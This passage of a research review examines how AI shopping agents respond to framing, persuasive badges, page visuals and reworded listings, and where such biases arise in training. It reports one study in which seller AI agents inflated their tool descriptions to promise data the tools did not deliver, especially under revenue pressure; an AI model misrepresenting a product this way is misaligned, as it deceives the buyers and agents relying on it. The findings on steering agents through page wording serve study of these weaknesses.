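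Chandramouli and Gernand had the models answer with a single letter and turned off Gemini's reasoning step, so their results apply to models that answer directly. Reasoning models may differ. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found them largely insensitive to whether a gamble was about winning or losing money.

The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. With at most one card open, the students chose the safe option 69% of the time in gain scenarios and 49% in loss scenarios. With more cards open, there was no clear difference. These results can't show that reading more cards reduced the framing effect in people, because the students decided for themselves how many to open. They also saw each topic in only one wording, always saw the gain scenarios first, and opened fewer cards in later scenarios, so fatigue or the topics themselves could have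 produced the same figures.

### Advice on the same odds

Most questions users bring to an agent have no option with a guaranteed outcome and are closer to "should I do this, given the odds?" *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 such questions about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user with $20,000 in savings is considering putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The researchers set the chance of success at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and had seven models answer yes, no or uncertain.

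The answer changed with the wording in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets, or 32.4%. Only 42 sets switched directly between yes and no, and 98.1% of the changes involved an uncertain answer, so a test that counted only switches between yes and no would have missed nearly all the changes. Most often, in 1,301 sets, a model was uncertain under gain wording and answered no under loss wording. In another 681, it went from yes to uncertain.

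GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive model, changing its answer in 63.3% of sets. GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% and Qwen3-VL-235B, the least sensitive, in 21.6%. Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers differed 34.3% of the time between the two wordings and 7.1% of the time between repeated runs of the same wording.

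The models also rated the risk of the proposed action on a five-point scale. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. If this carries over to products, wording should matter most for those that are unlikely to work well. Human raters who didn't know which wording a model had received also judged that the answers to loss wording presented more risk, by 0.27 points on average.

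Loss wording made models gamble more in the card study but made them more cautious in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The effects differed because the negative words described different things. The card study applied them to both options, including a certain loss, which made the gamble look like a way to avoid that loss. Zhang and colleagues applied them to one proposed action, which made that action look worse. The second case is effectively attribute framing. Product pages usually present this case, so a seller who read only about the disease problem would expect the wrong effect.

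Some other experiments also report strong framing effects, but they change more than the wording. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) had five models coach a team in a championship game with two minutes left. The models chose the most aggressive strategy in 85.6% of decisions when the team was 15 points behind and in 0.8% when the game was tied. But trailing by 15 is a different situation, and aggressive play is a sensible response to it. In his career scenario, the pattern reversed, and the models were more cautious when facing losses. Loss wording in auctions had the opposite effect to the one simple loss aversion predicts. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), agents that already bid too low underbid by about 29% more when the prompt gave them a starting sum and described outcomes as losses from it.

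### Return rates, refunds, insurance and fares

Return rates are the best-supported case because Buecheler and colleagues tested them in product descriptions, but their result depends on one product having gain wording and the other loss wording. If a shop lists every return rate in the same form, no product has that advantage. The wording could still affect whether the agent buys anything, which a forced choice between two products can't measure. An agent that compares several shops is more exposed to the effect because each shop writes its own descriptions.

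Refund terms are harder to test because their two versions often differ in content. "Free cancellation until June 1" doesn't rule out a partial refund on June 2, and "no refunds after June 1" doesn't guarantee a full refund on May 31. An agent that treats them differently may be responding to that difference rather than to the framing. A fair test would have to state the refund terms before and after the deadline in both versions.

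Insurance is a true risky choice. Suppose a ticket costs $200, the user has a 10% chance of having to cancel, and cover costs $20. A page can present the cover as a way to keep $180 of value for certain instead of a 90% chance of keeping all $200, or as a certain loss of $20 instead of a 10% chance of losing $200. An agent that behaved like the models in the card study would buy the cover under the first wording and decline it under the second. This prediction is uncertain because most insurance covers rarer events than the studies tested, and people often treat small probabilities differently. The gambles in the card study failed at least half the time, and the lowest chance of failure in the study by Zhang and colleagues was 20%.

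Fares can be worded as gains or losses without involving probabilities. When a flexible ticket costs $50 more than a basic one, an airline can describe the flexible ticket as $50 more or the basic ticket as $50 less. Kühberger lists this kind of pair among his examples of equivalent descriptions, but none of the experiments on models described here tested it. Buecheler and colleagues name travel and lodging as untested.

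The frame can come from the agent's instructions instead of the page. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 admitted 78.0% of candidates when asked about rejecting them and 37.5% when asked about admitting them. An agent that builds a shortlist by removing unsuitable products might therefore keep more products than one that picks suitable ones, though this is a guess based on a different task.

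On a live page, the effect of wording could depend on what the agent reads and what notes it takes. The agent may never open the page with the return policy, or it may find the same fact in a review with the opposite wording. If it writes "10% returned" in its notes for both products, the difference in wording is gone before it chooses. Zhang and colleagues removed most of the effect in a similar way, by stating both probabilities in every prompt. If the agent instead copies "9 out of 10 keep it", that wording stays in its notes until the purchase.

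The nearest evidence from an agent that acts over many steps is in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), where a simulated trading agent went along with another firm's request in 15 of 60 cases when the request stressed losses and in 6 of 60 when it stressed gains. The request was an attempt to persuade, and its versions probably did not state exactly the same facts. The card study, the study by Zhang and colleagues and the return-rate test all gave the model the reworded sentence directly, so none of them shows what happens when an agent has to find it. Researchers could test this in a mock shop by assigning the two wordings at random and recording which pages the agent opened and what it wrote down before it bought.

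## Badges, endorsements and warnings on product pages

A *persuasive label* is a short claim attached to a product, such as "best seller" or "limited edition". Unlike a reworded return rate, most labels give a shopper new information, so an agent that responds to one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Manuel Cherep of MIT and colleagues tested ten labels on 17 language models and 30 people, and concluded that agents are "strongly biased choosers".

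### How ABxLab edits a page

The team built ABxLab, software that fetches each page an agent requests, edits the HTML and passes the edited version to the agent. Researchers can therefore run experiments on an existing site without building a copy of it. In this study, ABxLab added a line of text under a product's title, and in some trials it also changed a price.

Each agent started with two product pages from a test shop open in separate tabs. It was told to visit both tabs, take notes, and then add the best product to the cart. It received the pages' text and structure but no pictures, and it could take at most ten actions.

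| Type of label | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Highly recommended by leading experts in the field | Wirecutter's top pick in its category |
| Popularity | A best seller | Purchased by more than 50,000 customers |
| Scarcity | Available only for the next hour | A limited edition |
| Warning | A newer version is available | Cannot be returned, final sale |
| Incentive | Free shipping | Buy 1 Get 1 Free |

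(Wirecutter is a product review site owned by the New York Times.)

The team combined the ten labels with 50 pairs of similar products and three conditions (no label, a label on the first product, and a label on the second), which made 1,500 set-ups. Each of the 17 models went through them three times, with a different kind of pair each time. In the first, unmatched set, ratings could differ by up to 10 points out of 100 and prices by up to 50%. The second set had equal ratings, and for the third, ABxLab also made the prices equal. This came to 76,500 trials, and follow-up tests brought the total above 80,000. The 30 people, recruited online, each made 50 choices from the unmatched pairs.

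The ten labels don't cover preselected defaults, which Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested in a separate task.

### Agents and people on the same pairs

The table shows effects in percentage points for six of the models and for people. Each effect is the gap between the two products' chances of purchase, because the team's statistical model compares the products within each pair. In an otherwise even pair, an effect of 62 points means the labelled product is bought about 81% of the time and its rival 19%. The labelled product's share is then 31 points above the 50% it would have on an unlabelled page. A warning counts as a label in favour of the other product.

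| Chooser | Higher rating, unmatched pairs | Lower price, unmatched pairs | Label, unmatched pairs | Label, equal ratings | Label, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
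| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

People saw only the unmatched pairs, so their 9.9 points are directly comparable only with the models' figures in the same column. On those pairs, labels shifted GPT-4o's choices about three times as much as people's. GPT-4o's 62.1 points come from pairs with equal price and rating, where people might also rely more on a label.

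Even on the unmatched pairs, labels moved only eight of the 17 models more than they moved people, and moved the other nine less. About 1,000 of the people's 1,500 decisions involved a label, so the human figure has a margin of error of at least 6 points in either direction. GPT-5's 13.4 is therefore not clearly different from the human figure.

The team bases its claim that every model is more sensitive than people on an average over viewing order, rating, price and labels. That average is about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 for the models. For many models, most of the difference comes from ratings and prices. People's responses to rating and price were too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because they had no money at stake.

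Labels may also matter less when there are more products. In a smaller test with 20 sets of three products, the label effect was 25.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 9.5 for GPT-5 and an insignificant 4.9 for o3. The effect of having the highest rating was between 74 and 98 points for the six models in that test.

### Which of these responses are mistakes

An agent told to buy the best product should prefer a higher rating and, other things being equal, a lower price. GPT-5's 61.8-point response to ratings is therefore not in itself a bias, and people's 5-point response may show carelessness rather than good judgment.

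When two products have the same price and rating, a label is a good enough reason to choose one over the other, even if it is only weak evidence of quality. The study's largest label effects occurred under these conditions, so they are weaker evidence of bias than its smaller effects.

Several labels also describe real advantages or drawbacks, such as free shipping, which saves money. Both warnings significantly affected choices, but a shopper has good reason to avoid a product that can't be returned or has been replaced by a newer version. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect of the ten labels. With prices and ratings equal, its effect was 58.0 points for consumables such as chocolate and 49.0 for durable goods such as cameras. Few people need two cameras, but the free one still has value because a shopper can give it away or sell it.

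The Wirecutter label had the largest effect in all three sets of pairs, and it seems to account for most of the labels' effect on people. A reviewer's recommendation is evidence of quality if it is real. The researchers had made this one up, but the agents could not tell from the page, so trusting it makes them gullible rather than inconsistent. The results of Buecheler and colleagues suggest that models consider whether an endorsement is relevant. The praise from audio experts barely affected GPT-4o's choice of a coffee machine, but it counted against the machine for Jev, which never chose it in 144 trials at equal prices.

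When the products in a pair are not matched, an agent can give a label too much weight relative to the real differences between them. ABxLab's percentages don't show how much weight would be too much. Expressing the label's effect as an equivalent difference in price would come closer, but someone would still have to decide how much a Wirecutter recommendation is worth.

The objection does not apply to the effects of viewing order, because the order of two tabs carries no information about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano bought the product it viewed first about 95% of the time. Almost nothing on the page affected its choices, which is why labels had no measurable effect.

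The models also weighed price and rating gaps in a way that is hard to defend. In an extra test with a wider range of gaps, models were more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, but being much cheaper helped little more than being slightly cheaper. Ratings had a similar, nearly all-or-nothing effect. The main results suggest that many models compare ratings first, use prices to break ties and turn to labels last. For o3, the effect of a lower price rose from 15.2 to 83.3 points when ratings were equal, and labels became important only when prices were equal too.

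Suppose one pair of headphones costs $40 and has a rating of 80%, and another costs $60 and has 81%. An agent that compares ratings first buys the second pair, paying $20 more for a one-point difference that a handful of reviews could produce. This choice breaks none of the four standards of consistent choice, but it serves most users badly. It is fair to call the models "strongly biased" for their order effects, but a better criticism of how they handle ratings and prices is that they ignore how large the differences are.

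A label could do more harm in an open search than in this test, where agents were instructed to visit both tabs. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents took significantly fewer steps when pages had discount or best-seller badges. Their agents tended to stop once they had found an item they could justify. If a badge ends the search early, the agent may never see a better product.

### Stated preferences act like a switch

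In the main ABxLab trials, the agent had no information about the user. A further experiment with six models added a one-sentence profile, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." Other profiles described the user as less concerned about price or ratings, or described how much the user trusted experts.

The agents followed these profiles to extremes. When the profile said the user distrusted expert recommendations, the label had almost no effect, but price and rating still influenced the agents' choices. When it said the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents chose the labelled product almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. The agents followed the profiles about price and ratings in much the same way.

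One sentence removed most of the labels' effect, which helps users who want protection from labels and weakens the idea that agents can't resist them. But someone who values expert advice usually still cares about price, and an agent that ignores everything except the advice has misunderstood them. In a few cases, distrust of experts led the agent to avoid the recommended product, although distrust is rarely a reason to do more than ignore a recommendation.

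*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between several Amazon sellers offering the same product. Without guidance, different models prioritized different factors. Telling them to focus on price or delivery time changed which sellers they picked.

### Treats, necessities and gift cards

The setting of a purchase can suggest a preference that the user never stated. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of the same product, such as a chef's knife. The test covered 100 products and about 140,000 trials, all of them text prompts rather than web pages. Before the choice, the prompt described either a pleasure-oriented or a practical context. There were five such pairs:

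- considering an upgrade, or replacing something routinely
- browsing a page of staff picks, or a comparison page sorted by price
- paying with a gift card, or from a checking account
- buying a treat after earning a small reward, or making an ordinary purchase
- thinking about how the product would improve the experience, or about completing the purchase

Every model chose the premium version more often in the pleasure-oriented contexts, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a treat had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% compared with an ordinary purchase. The gift card had the smallest effect, raising them by 36%.

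Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on the context. A user who mentions wanting a treat probably does want something nicer. The shift with a gift card is harder to justify because, according to the prompt, the user would keep any unspent balance under either form of payment, so saving a dollar was worth about the same either way. The shop controls only whether the page shows staff picks or a list sorted by price, and a seller of premium goods would prefer staff picks regardless of what the user wants.

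The models also leaned towards premium products when the prompt said only that the user needed the item. Their choices in this neutral condition were 2.8 times closer to those in the pleasure-oriented contexts than to those in the practical ones, so the difference came mostly from practical contexts making them less likely to choose the premium version. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents with minimal instructions leaned towards cheap products instead. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither default seems safe to assume for agents in general.

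Earlier shopping questions also affected later choices. The researchers placed eight questions about other products, without their answers, before a question with no context of its own. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight earlier questions were practical and 74% when all eight were pleasure-oriented. Past purchases could similarly influence an agent that keeps its shopping history in memory, though the researchers didn't test this.

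According to the theory behind the experiment, a pleasure-oriented context makes human buyers care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, and the reverse of both in 12%. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent will tolerate price increases better on a luxurious page, even if the agent buys the premium version more often there. Sun and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the comparison with human buyers relies on earlier research.

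### Colour, size and pictures

A coloured background normally adds no facts about a product, so favouring a product for its background is much harder to defend than favouring one for an endorsement. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 48 visual changes on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They altered only the appearance of the first item on each page, then measured how often four agents clicked it. The agents saw screenshots and could scroll, and each version of a page got 50 trials.

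Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. OpenAI's computer-use agent clicked the item 36.4% of the time on the original pages and 49.6% of the time with an orange background. Enlarging the item's card by half raised Qwen3-VL-8B's click rate from 32% to 68%. Moving the item to a sidebar cut the rate for OpenAI's agent to 5.5%. Fonts and text colours mostly made little difference, although the small agent UI-TARS 7B clicked more often when the text was larger.

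These are the best and worst of 48 results, so some probably overstate the true effects. The effect of a colour may also not carry over to another shade or another model. GLM-4.1v-9B, for example, clicked the item 28% of the time on the original pages, 77% with a green background and 6% with a purple one. Such swings clearly violate invariance to description, but they would be hard for a seller to exploit without testing each model. They also can't affect an agent that reads only reduced HTML.

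Blurring the product picture rarely changed the click rate, but blurring the whole card, including its text, reduced it sharply, so the agents seem to have relied mainly on the words. Pictures matter more when the choice is based on them, as in *Visual Persuasion* (2026). An image generator repeatedly edited the lighting, composition or background of product photos, and the edited versions won significantly more often in direct comparisons. According to the project page for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the edits also influenced people's choices.

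Vision models sometimes react to a shop's displays about as strongly as people do. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) used three newer models to simulate shoppers choosing groceries from pictures of store shelves. A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied a product's purchases by 1.40, within the range of 1.37 to 1.54 measured for displays in real American stores. But the researchers asked the models to act as particular households and used a fixed formula to turn each model's stated interest into a chance of purchase, so the result is better evidence about simulating shoppers than about agents that buy for a user.

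### Listings written for machine readers

If agents respond to how sellers present their products, sellers have a reason to write for those agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs of this in more than six million Etsy listings, comparing those created before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

They first had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing. Then they trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict this decision from the listing's text, and another copy to predict it without the text. The information in a listing x about a decision y, measured in bits, is

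information = log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ P(y)

The researchers balanced the sample so that half the decisions were "select", so P(y) is one half. If a model that reads the listing gives the actual decision a probability of 80%, the listing contains about 0.68 bits of information about that decision. The maximum is 1 bit, which occurs when the model gives the actual decision a probability of 100%.

Listings from before ChatGPT averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase. The typical probability that the model assigned to the actual decision rose from about 78% to 86%, so agents' decisions became easier to predict from the text. Agents did not necessarily select more listings, because text can also make a product easier to reject.

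Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings without changing their facts added only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose can't account for most of the increase. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no detectable change. Controlling for price, ratings, reviews and discounts reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. In a survey, people's choices did not become more predictable in the same way, with an estimated change of −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014).

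The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers were writing for agents. The measure jumped soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined. That jump is harder to explain this way, because the chatbot could not yet browse live listings. The measure rose again after ChatGPT gained web search in October 2024, which fits the idea better. The data also come from a single November 2025 snapshot, so the older group contains only listings that had stayed on the site for about three years or more, and these may differ from listings that disappeared.

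More informative listings could help buyers. If a clearer description helps an agent reject unsuitable products, the agent becomes more useful as well as more predictable. The word patterns don't suggest that sellers simply added praise, since many positive words made the agent's decisions less predictable, while "scarce" and "junk" made them more predictable. The study is good evidence that Etsy listings changed in a way that affects language models, but it can't show that sellers intended this or that the changes mislead agents.

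Sellers can gain from rewording even when they stay truthful. Buecheler and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product description in twelve ways, keeping the facts and sales claims the same. GPT-4o accepted a price premium of between 2.3% and 8.0% for the product, depending on the version.

AI agents that act as sellers may not stay truthful. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated markets in which seller agents offered software tools to other agents and could revise their descriptions. The sellers rewrote them in 77% to 100% of their turns. In all 20 markets, the descriptions came to promise more than the originals had, including data that the tools did not deliver. In the worst cases, sellers also copied the most successful descriptions until many descriptions read alike. In a rerun with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, adding a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tools returned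 made the exaggeration mild. Telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse.

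## Where the biases come from in training

Psychologists often explain biases in human choice as side effects of shortcuts that people need because their time and attention are limited. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) similarly derives many features of human thinking from limits on time, computation and communication. Someone with half an hour to choose among forty pairs of headphones can't study them all, so trusting a "best seller" badge may be worth the occasional mistake. A language model can read all forty listings in seconds and doesn't get tired. It has other limits, such as how much text it can take in at once, but they don't obviously explain why GPT-4o would pay more for headphones because of how a return rate is worded.

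Training could produce these biases in several ways. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly written by people, and it may pick up their errors. Developers then turn this *base model* into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good answers, which is called *instruction tuning*, and usually also by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Biased examples or raters could add more errors. The biases may also have little to do with human error. A number that has just appeared in a text is often a good guide to the next one, so a model trained on prediction may rely on nearby numbers even when they are irrelevant.

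### Base models and their tuned versions

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions from the same families. It tested them for the attraction effect, using frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, and for two other biases. The *certainty effect* is an excessive preference for sure things. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when the chances become 80% and 100%. Both chances have quadrupled, so a consistent chooser wouldn't switch. *Belief bias* means judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but the flaw is easier to miss than in the same argument about invented objects.

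For decoys and certainty, the bias score is the target's share of choices when the biasing feature is present minus its share when the feature is absent. For belief bias, the score compares answers about real objects with answers about invented ones. A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

| Bias | GPT-3 base | GPT-3 tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B tuned |
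|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target more expensive | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, target cheaper | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned GPT-3 in the table was trained on both instructions and human feedback. An earlier version, which the researchers treat as tuned on instructions alone, had a certainty score of 0.24, so human feedback may have added to the bias. But OpenAI hasn't published exactly how the versions differ.

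Scores for certainty and belief rose in every family, though T5's rise in the certainty effect was not significant. The decoy scores are harder to interpret because a model can score below zero while ignoring the products. If every order is equally common, a model that always takes the last option picks the target in half the trials with two options and a third of the trials with three, for a decoy score of 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. Base GPT-3 took the last option almost every time, which explains its scores of −0.15 and −0.17. Part of the rise after tuning therefore shows only that the model had started to respond to the products. A score above zero means that the decoy raised the target's share, which happened in three of the six tuned results. GPT-4, which had no public base version for comparison, scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product and 0.05 when it was the cheaper one.

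The tuned T5's −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model already chose the more expensive product, the target, nearly every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. Given a decoy at a still higher price, it sometimes bought the decoy instead.

A low score in a base model can also mean that the model didn't follow the question. When the researchers showed base Mistral a few unrelated choices to demonstrate the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. At least in Mistral, the bias seems to predate instruction tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

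Other early comparisons disagree about what tuning does. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, attribute two biases in moral advice to tuning for chatbot use: a preference for inaction and a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. An agent with this "no" bias could give a user opposite advice when asked "should I buy this?" in one session and "should I skip this?" in another.

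### Swapping the instruction data

The same group studied the question again with a better design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, a method they call *cross-tuning*. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, making twelve models, and measured 32 biases in each, including anchoring and framing. Similar bias profiles among models with the same instruction data would suggest that this data is the main source of bias, while similar profiles among models with the same base would suggest that pretraining is.

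The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other group. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap considerably.

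These results also weaken the earlier impression that tuning generally adds bias. After tuning, OLMo's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and its belief score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, although its belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

However, all twelve models had some instruction tuning, so cross-tuning can show that the base largely determines which biases a tuned model has, but not that the base would show them without tuning. The two base models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so human text may not fully explain why their biases differ. And because the main comparison combines all 32 biases, it provides little evidence about decoys in particular.

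### What the later stages of training add

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a simpler bias, the tendency to repeat one answer when many would do, through every stage of Olmo-3-7B's training. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned version answered "Monarch" every time, and it gave the same answer in 93% of everyday scenarios that posed the question. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of runs but in only 13% of the scenarios. The researchers call the first bias deep and the second shallow. By analogy, an agent that picks the same headphone brand however the user phrases the request would have a deep bias.

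The base model had a deep bias on 9.8% of 4,442 such questions and a shallow bias on 8.0%. By the end of training, these shares had risen to 12.6% and 38.9%. Pretraining thus accounted for most of the deep biases, while each later stage mainly added shallow ones, which depend on wording.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for such effects. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B" or an irrelevant fact about option B. They focused on *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, and reset selected heads to the values they had without the cue. In three of five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, across four types of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads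 reversed at most 8%.

Most base models already followed the cues in plain text. In the chat format that assistants use, they gave few correct answers to begin with, so there were few for a cue to change. Training one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat format about as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The final stage, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In plain text, however, tuned models followed cues less than their base models did in four of six comparisons.

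This may help explain a conflicting result in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), where four of five base models switched answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned counterparts. Prompt format probably isn't the full explanation, since the base models in *Instructed to Bias* were given plain-text questions and mostly still scored near zero on certainty and belief.

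Most plausibly, pretraining supplies the tendency, and tuning determines when it appears and how strongly. Pretraining also influences the human-preference stage. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in the models that score answers during that stage to their base models. Applying this to product pages is still an extrapolation from exam questions. An irrelevant fact about a wrong answer resembles a serial number in a listing, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test purchases, and the eight heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

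### Copying what people did

Models may learn biases from text about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy human behaviour even when it reveals no preference, or when the text describes it as a mistake. They ran each of two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, 100 separate times per condition.

In the first test, the prompt described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. It added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, or the reverse. The models then chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure payment in one of the currencies. When the sure payment was also 10, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference, taking the payment in the favoured currency but not in the other. When it was 5, 17.0% did. Following the preference could be reasonable here, because people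 might have a good reason for it.

In the second test, the prompt reported that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same, so the choices were no longer good evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o interpreted the choices as a preference for Tenits in every run.

The other tests concerned loss aversion. After reading that participants in a fictitious experiment had avoided losses, Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains. After reading that participants had sought gains, it weighted them about 0.94 times. GPT-4o's figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. It made almost no difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43. The researchers also gave the models abstracts of real reviews. With one that reported a human figure of 1.96, GPT-4o's own figure was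 1.79. With one that reported 1.07, it was 1.04. (Yechiam co-wrote the second review.)

The real abstracts are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. A model that took this literally had little to base its answer on except what people had done. More generally, all these experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they show what a model does with a report it has just read. Whether it learned its biases from similar reports during training has to be inferred.

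The prompt case matters in itself for a browsing agent, because product pages are full of reports about what other people bought. But the indifference to sample size may not hold there. In the price-equivalent audit, GPT-4o accepted a far higher premium for a best-seller claim with 100,000 customers than for one with 1,000.

### Following an anchor through the model

With anchoring, researchers can trace the effect of a single number. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) does this with *log-probability attribution*, which measures how much one part of a prompt changes the probability of each answer. In a typical prompt, a spinner stops at 10 or 65, and the model has to guess the percentage of UN members that are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by probability, instead of sampling one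 guess.

He then divided the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison with the anchor, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. Deleting these parts in every combination gives 16 prompts. The anchor's contribution to an answer y is the average change in log-probability when the number is added to each of the eight combinations S of the other parts:

β(y) = (1/8) Σ [log P(y | S with anchor) − log P(y | S)]

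A contribution of 0.69 means that the anchor roughly doubles the answer's probability.

Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised the estimate, with a median shift of 7.17 percentage points. That gives an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original human experiment, though the questions differed. None of the six models was instruction-tuned, so these shifts must come from pretraining or from how such networks process numbers.

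The attribution results were less consistent. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates often rose with the anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell. This can happen because the measure averages the contribution over all 101 answers. It records whether an anchor of 65 makes percentage answers in general more probable than an anchor of 10 does, so it can miss a shift from low answers to high ones.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring inside the model using *circuit localisation*. This method treats a model as a network of connected components and looks for a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items with nine answers and put a sentence about a slot machine before each, containing either an anchor or a string of Xs. They then measured the model's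 score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer equal to the anchor, so a smaller difference means a stronger anchoring effect.

To test a set of connections, the researchers kept them as they were in the run with Xs and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points without the anchor and by 1 with it. If keeping the selected connections restores the lead to 4.6, they account for (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 90%, of the anchor's effect. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for selecting connections recovered 92% to 97% of the effect, and the matching method for whole components recovered 60% to 71%. Some advantage was likely because connections are a finer unit, but the result gives little support to the idea that developers could remove a single faulty component.

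About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors, and those found with one type of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Base and tuned models also shared about two thirds of their most important connections, but those found in one worked less well in the other. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29%.

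All four models in the study showed anchoring, including the two base models. Tuning strengthened the effect of both low and high anchors in Qwen, but in Llama it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones. In tuned Qwen, both anchors shifted answers in the expected direction on 66% of items when the menu had nine answers, but on only 2% when it had two. A test of anchoring with two products could therefore miss an effect that a longer list would reveal.

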